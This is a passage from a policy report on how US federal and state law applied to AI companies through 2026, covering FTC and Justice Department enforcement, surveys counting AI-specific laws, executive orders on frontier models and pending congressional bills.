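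Other cases followed. In May 2026, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men who, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, had posted thousands of images and videos of actresses, singers and others. In June, the government used the Act to seize two domains that were publishing hundreds of thousands of fakes, according to the department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*.

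Enforcement against platforms is newer and has mostly consisted of warnings. The FTC, which enforces the removal duty, wrote to 15 large companies before the deadline, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X. When the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints. The next day it warned 12 companies that they seemed to have no process for removal requests. These companies have "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC (2026) said each violation could bring a penalty of up to $53,088. The letters suggest that the agency believes the removal duty covers AI fakes. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that the letters contained no formal finding and that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" remains unclear. In late September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*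 (2026) was still asking the public to report platforms. No FTC lawsuit against a platform under the Act has come to light, though there may be one.

### The Rytr reversal

The FTC also reversed one of its own AI orders. Rytr sells a writing assistant whose features included generating customer reviews. In 2024 the agency alleged that this feature gave users a way to deceive shoppers, and Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer any service for generating reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the chairman under Trump, dissented. In the AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025, which the law blog Inside Privacy describes as the FTC's first action to carry out the plan.

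The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says that a company can violate Section 5 by supplying others with the means to deceive, but that this normally requires one of three things: the company provides deceptive marketing material, the product is inherently deceptive, or the company knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint against Rytr showed none of these. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the agency had not alleged that anyone published a false one, and the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. Ferguson had argued in dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

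The statute stayed the same, but one company was no longer bound by its order, and the FTC adopted a narrower reading of when a toolmaker is responsible for what its users do. A future commission could return to the broader reading. But in the same document, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or deceive consumers about what AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example.

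### Is existing law enough?

Critics of relying on older statutes argue that they fit AI badly and apply only after someone has been hurt. The Air AI settlement supports this view, since its operators would pay $50,000, a fifth of what one customer allegedly lost. The Rytr decision also weakens the case for older statutes, because a general-purpose model nearly always has honest uses and its developer seldom knows what a particular user intends. Experts also warn that criminal cases like Strahler's are increasingly difficult to prosecute, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). Cole describes an August 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals panel, relying on decades-old precedent, held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they depict no real child. The defendant still faced charges for producing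 and distributing them.

The reply is that a law against a result still applies when the tool changes. The FTC acted against Workado without first defining AI or waiting for Congress to define it. Prosecutors can likewise use fraud law against someone who clones a voice. The Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) describes a man who used AI to imitate a popular streamer and took about $260,000 in cryptocurrency from investors. Some existing law also applies before any harm occurs. The FDA reviews many devices before sale, and a lender must be able to explain a rejection from the first day it uses a model.

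Both sides have a point, but they mostly disagree about whether the law is adequate, and the critics assume there is law to enforce. The critics' objection is strongest where an injury would be too large to compensate afterwards, or where the victim cannot discover that a model was involved. A rejected borrower gets a letter with reasons, but Title VII gives a rejected job applicant no equivalent right, so someone in Mobley's position may have to sue to find out how the software works.

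## Surveys of federal law and the gap they reveal

Lawsuits and settlements show that federal law applied to AI companies, but not how much federal law is specifically about AI or whom it binds. Two congressional agencies and one university have tried to count the AI-specific law. Their totals for 2025 range from fewer than 30 to 94, mainly because each counted something different.

### Three counts

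The largest figure comes from a GAO report published in September 2025. GAO staff read five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents, and found 94 AI requirements that were still current in July and affected the whole government. All of them fall on federal bodies, including 15 on OMB and nine on the White House's science office. Many of the 94 are administrative. For example, OMB must provide AI training for certain civil servants, and the National Science Foundation must review a scholarship program. Even the requirement closest to industry, that contracts for language models follow Trump's "unbiased AI" principles, is an instruction to the agencies that buy the models.

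Trump issued four of those six executive orders in 2025, so the administration was adding AI requirements for agencies as well as removing them. Agencies have been slow to act on GAO's advice about fully meeting such requirements. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations, and the other 16 had not carried out theirs.

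The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since 2017, and that fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were AI provisions in defense or spending legislation. The broadest was arguably the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which mostly set up offices and committees and supported research.

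None of these laws gave an agency broad authority over the development or use of AI, and none prohibited its use. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed about two weeks before the survey came out, doesn't really change that finding, because it punishes people for publishing certain images, not for using AI to make them. The survey leaves out export controls, which matter for frontier developers.

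Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, gives a similar figure of 25 AI-related acts of Congress from 2016 to 2025. It also counts 58 AI-related federal regulations in 2025 alone. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025), counted 59 for 2024 and 25 for 2023. According to the appendix to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the new count used the same method as before, a keyword search for "artificial intelligence" in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The 2024 and 2025 totals are therefore roughly comparable and seem to show that federal regulation of AI barely slowed after the revocation.

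But the sources of the documents changed a great deal. In 2024 the health department issued the most, with 14, and no other body issued more than seven. In 2025 the Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58. The number of documents from outside that office therefore fell from at least 52 to 30.

### What counts as a regulation

Stanford HAI uses the word "regulation" loosely. Its total includes executive orders, which mostly instruct agencies, and it can include guidance. One of the 2024 items it highlighted was a Federal Election Commission document explaining that campaign law is "technology neutral". A keyword search also doesn't distinguish new rules from repeals, so 58 notices abolishing AI rules would produce the same total as 58 adopting them.

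This happened on a small scale in 2025. EO 14179, in which Trump told agencies to undo actions taken under Biden's order, counts as one regulation, and so does the AI Diffusion Rule, the export control that the Commerce Department abandoned in May. Both are among the seven 2025 items that Stanford HAI describes in detail. The table sorts all seven by whether they place a duty on private AI developers and gives their Federal Register publication dates.

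| Item | Date in 2025 | What it does | Duty on private AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department rule on sensitive data | 8 January | Bans or restricts transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to countries such as China | Yes, as on other companies |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 15 January | Extends export licensing for advanced chips and some model weights | Yes, but abandoned in May |
| Order on AI data centers | 17 January | Offers federal land for data centers | Only for companies that lease the land |
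| EO 14179 | 31 January | Tells agencies to remove obstacles to AI | No |
| Order on AI education | 28 April | Sets up a task force and a student competition | No |
| Order on AI exports | 28 July | Promotes sales of American AI abroad | No |
| EO 14365 | 16 December | Directs federal action against state AI laws | No |

Only two of the seven place duties directly on private companies in general, and both date from the last two weeks of Biden's presidency. The seven are a selection, so the proportion may differ among the other 51. Still, they show that the total of 58 is a poor measure of how much the government required of AI companies.

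The AI Diffusion Rule would have been the best evidence against the claim that no federal rule covered frontier developers. It required a license to export the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the proposed reporting rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

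### A frontier model released in mid-2025

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in the first half of 2025 and releases it publicly in July. That size was realistic at the time. The Congressional Research Service cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that found one model, xAI's Grok-3, had passed 10^26 operations by May.

The company does not need a license to train the model and does not have to tell the government about it. The Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required reporting, but it never took effect. The department could still have sent the company a one-off survey.

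Some federal rules do apply to the company's dealings abroad. It could buy advanced chips for a data center in Texas without an export license, but would need one to ship the same chips to China under older controls that remained in force. The Justice Department's data rule, which took effect in April 2025, could stop it from selling Americans' health records to a Chinese company. A Treasury Department rule in force since January could require it to notify the government of an investment in a Chinese AI developer, or forbid the deal. These rules are binding, and the Treasury rule specifically addresses AI. But they concern national security, and a company with no such dealings could comply without testing its model for dangerous abilities.

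No general federal law requires that testing. The company could offer the model for testing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. Companies could legally refuse to sign such agreements, and the government testers could find flaws and suggest fixes but could not block a release.

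The company also needs no federal approval to release the model, but ordinary law applies to how it sells it. If the company falsely advertises that outside experts found the model safe, the FTC can sue. If it markets the model for diagnosing strokes, it will probably need the FDA's permission first. If it sells the model to a federal agency, it may have to accept the government's contract terms. But a company that makes no false claims and sells a general-purpose chatbot to the public avoids all of these. It also has no general federal duty to report a serious accident involving the model.

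The gap in federal law was therefore fairly specific. No binding federal rule required a frontier developer to test a general-purpose model, report on it or get a license before releasing it to the public. In the European Union, by contrast, the law from 2 August 2025 required providers of general-purpose models to make transparency disclosures and, if their models posed systemic risks, to assess those risks.

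### State laws and EO 14365

Stanford HAI counted 150 AI-related laws passed by states in 2025, up from 131 the year before. California passed 20, Texas 12 and New York 10. The count again mixes different kinds of laws. Montana's "right to compute" law mainly limits the state's own power to restrict computing. But some of the laws clearly bind companies, such as a Utah law signed in March 2025 that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and prohibits selling users' health data to third parties.

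State law would have added little to the frontier company's duties in July 2025, because the most relevant laws were not yet in force. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to test certain large models before release. He signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), SB 53 requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers. A broader Texas law also took effect in January 2026, after legislators removed most of its duties for private companies. Colorado postponed the main deadlines in its law against algorithmic discrimination until mid-2026.

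These state laws are evidence against calling AI "unregulated" in the United States, but not against the claim that there were no federal rules. Both the Congressional Research Service and Stanford HAI say states legislated because broad federal regulation was absent.

The federal government then tried to restrain the states. In July 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. In December Trump issued EO 14365, under which the Justice Department must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department must identify the laws it considers too burdensome. Agencies may also withhold some funding from states that have such laws. The order calls for a uniform federal standard to override conflicting state laws, but it would leave child safety, data centers and state governments' own purchases of AI to the states.

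A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so state AI laws remain binding unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. The Justice Department has since intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law, as Pillsbury reported in June 2026. Trump's call for a national AI standard in EO 14365 also supports part of the "Wild West" claim, because it implies that no such standard existed.

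### Federal action in 2026

The administration became more involved with frontier models in 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, this began in April with the announcement that a new Anthropic model, Mythos, posed serious cybersecurity risks. On 2 June Trump signed EO 14409. The order directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

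The order also creates a voluntary framework for examining frontier models before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls this the administration's "first direct engagement" with such evaluations. The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks, and developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Another firm, Alston & Bird, points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models.

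According to the Center for American Progress, the administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Developers may feel unable to refuse, because the government is an important customer and can make trouble for them in other ways. But informal pressure on one company at a time is different from a rule that binds all of them, and a developer could still decline without violating EO 14409.

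Binding duties would probably have to come from Congress, which has several proposals:

- In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a 269-page draft in the House. Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that it would impose requirements on certain "large frontier developers" and override state laws on developing AI models for three years, while leaving state laws on using AI in place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
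- The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.
- Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

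*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, of which these are only a few. None of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. If the company in the example released its model now, it might have to publish safety information under California law, but it would still not need federal permission.
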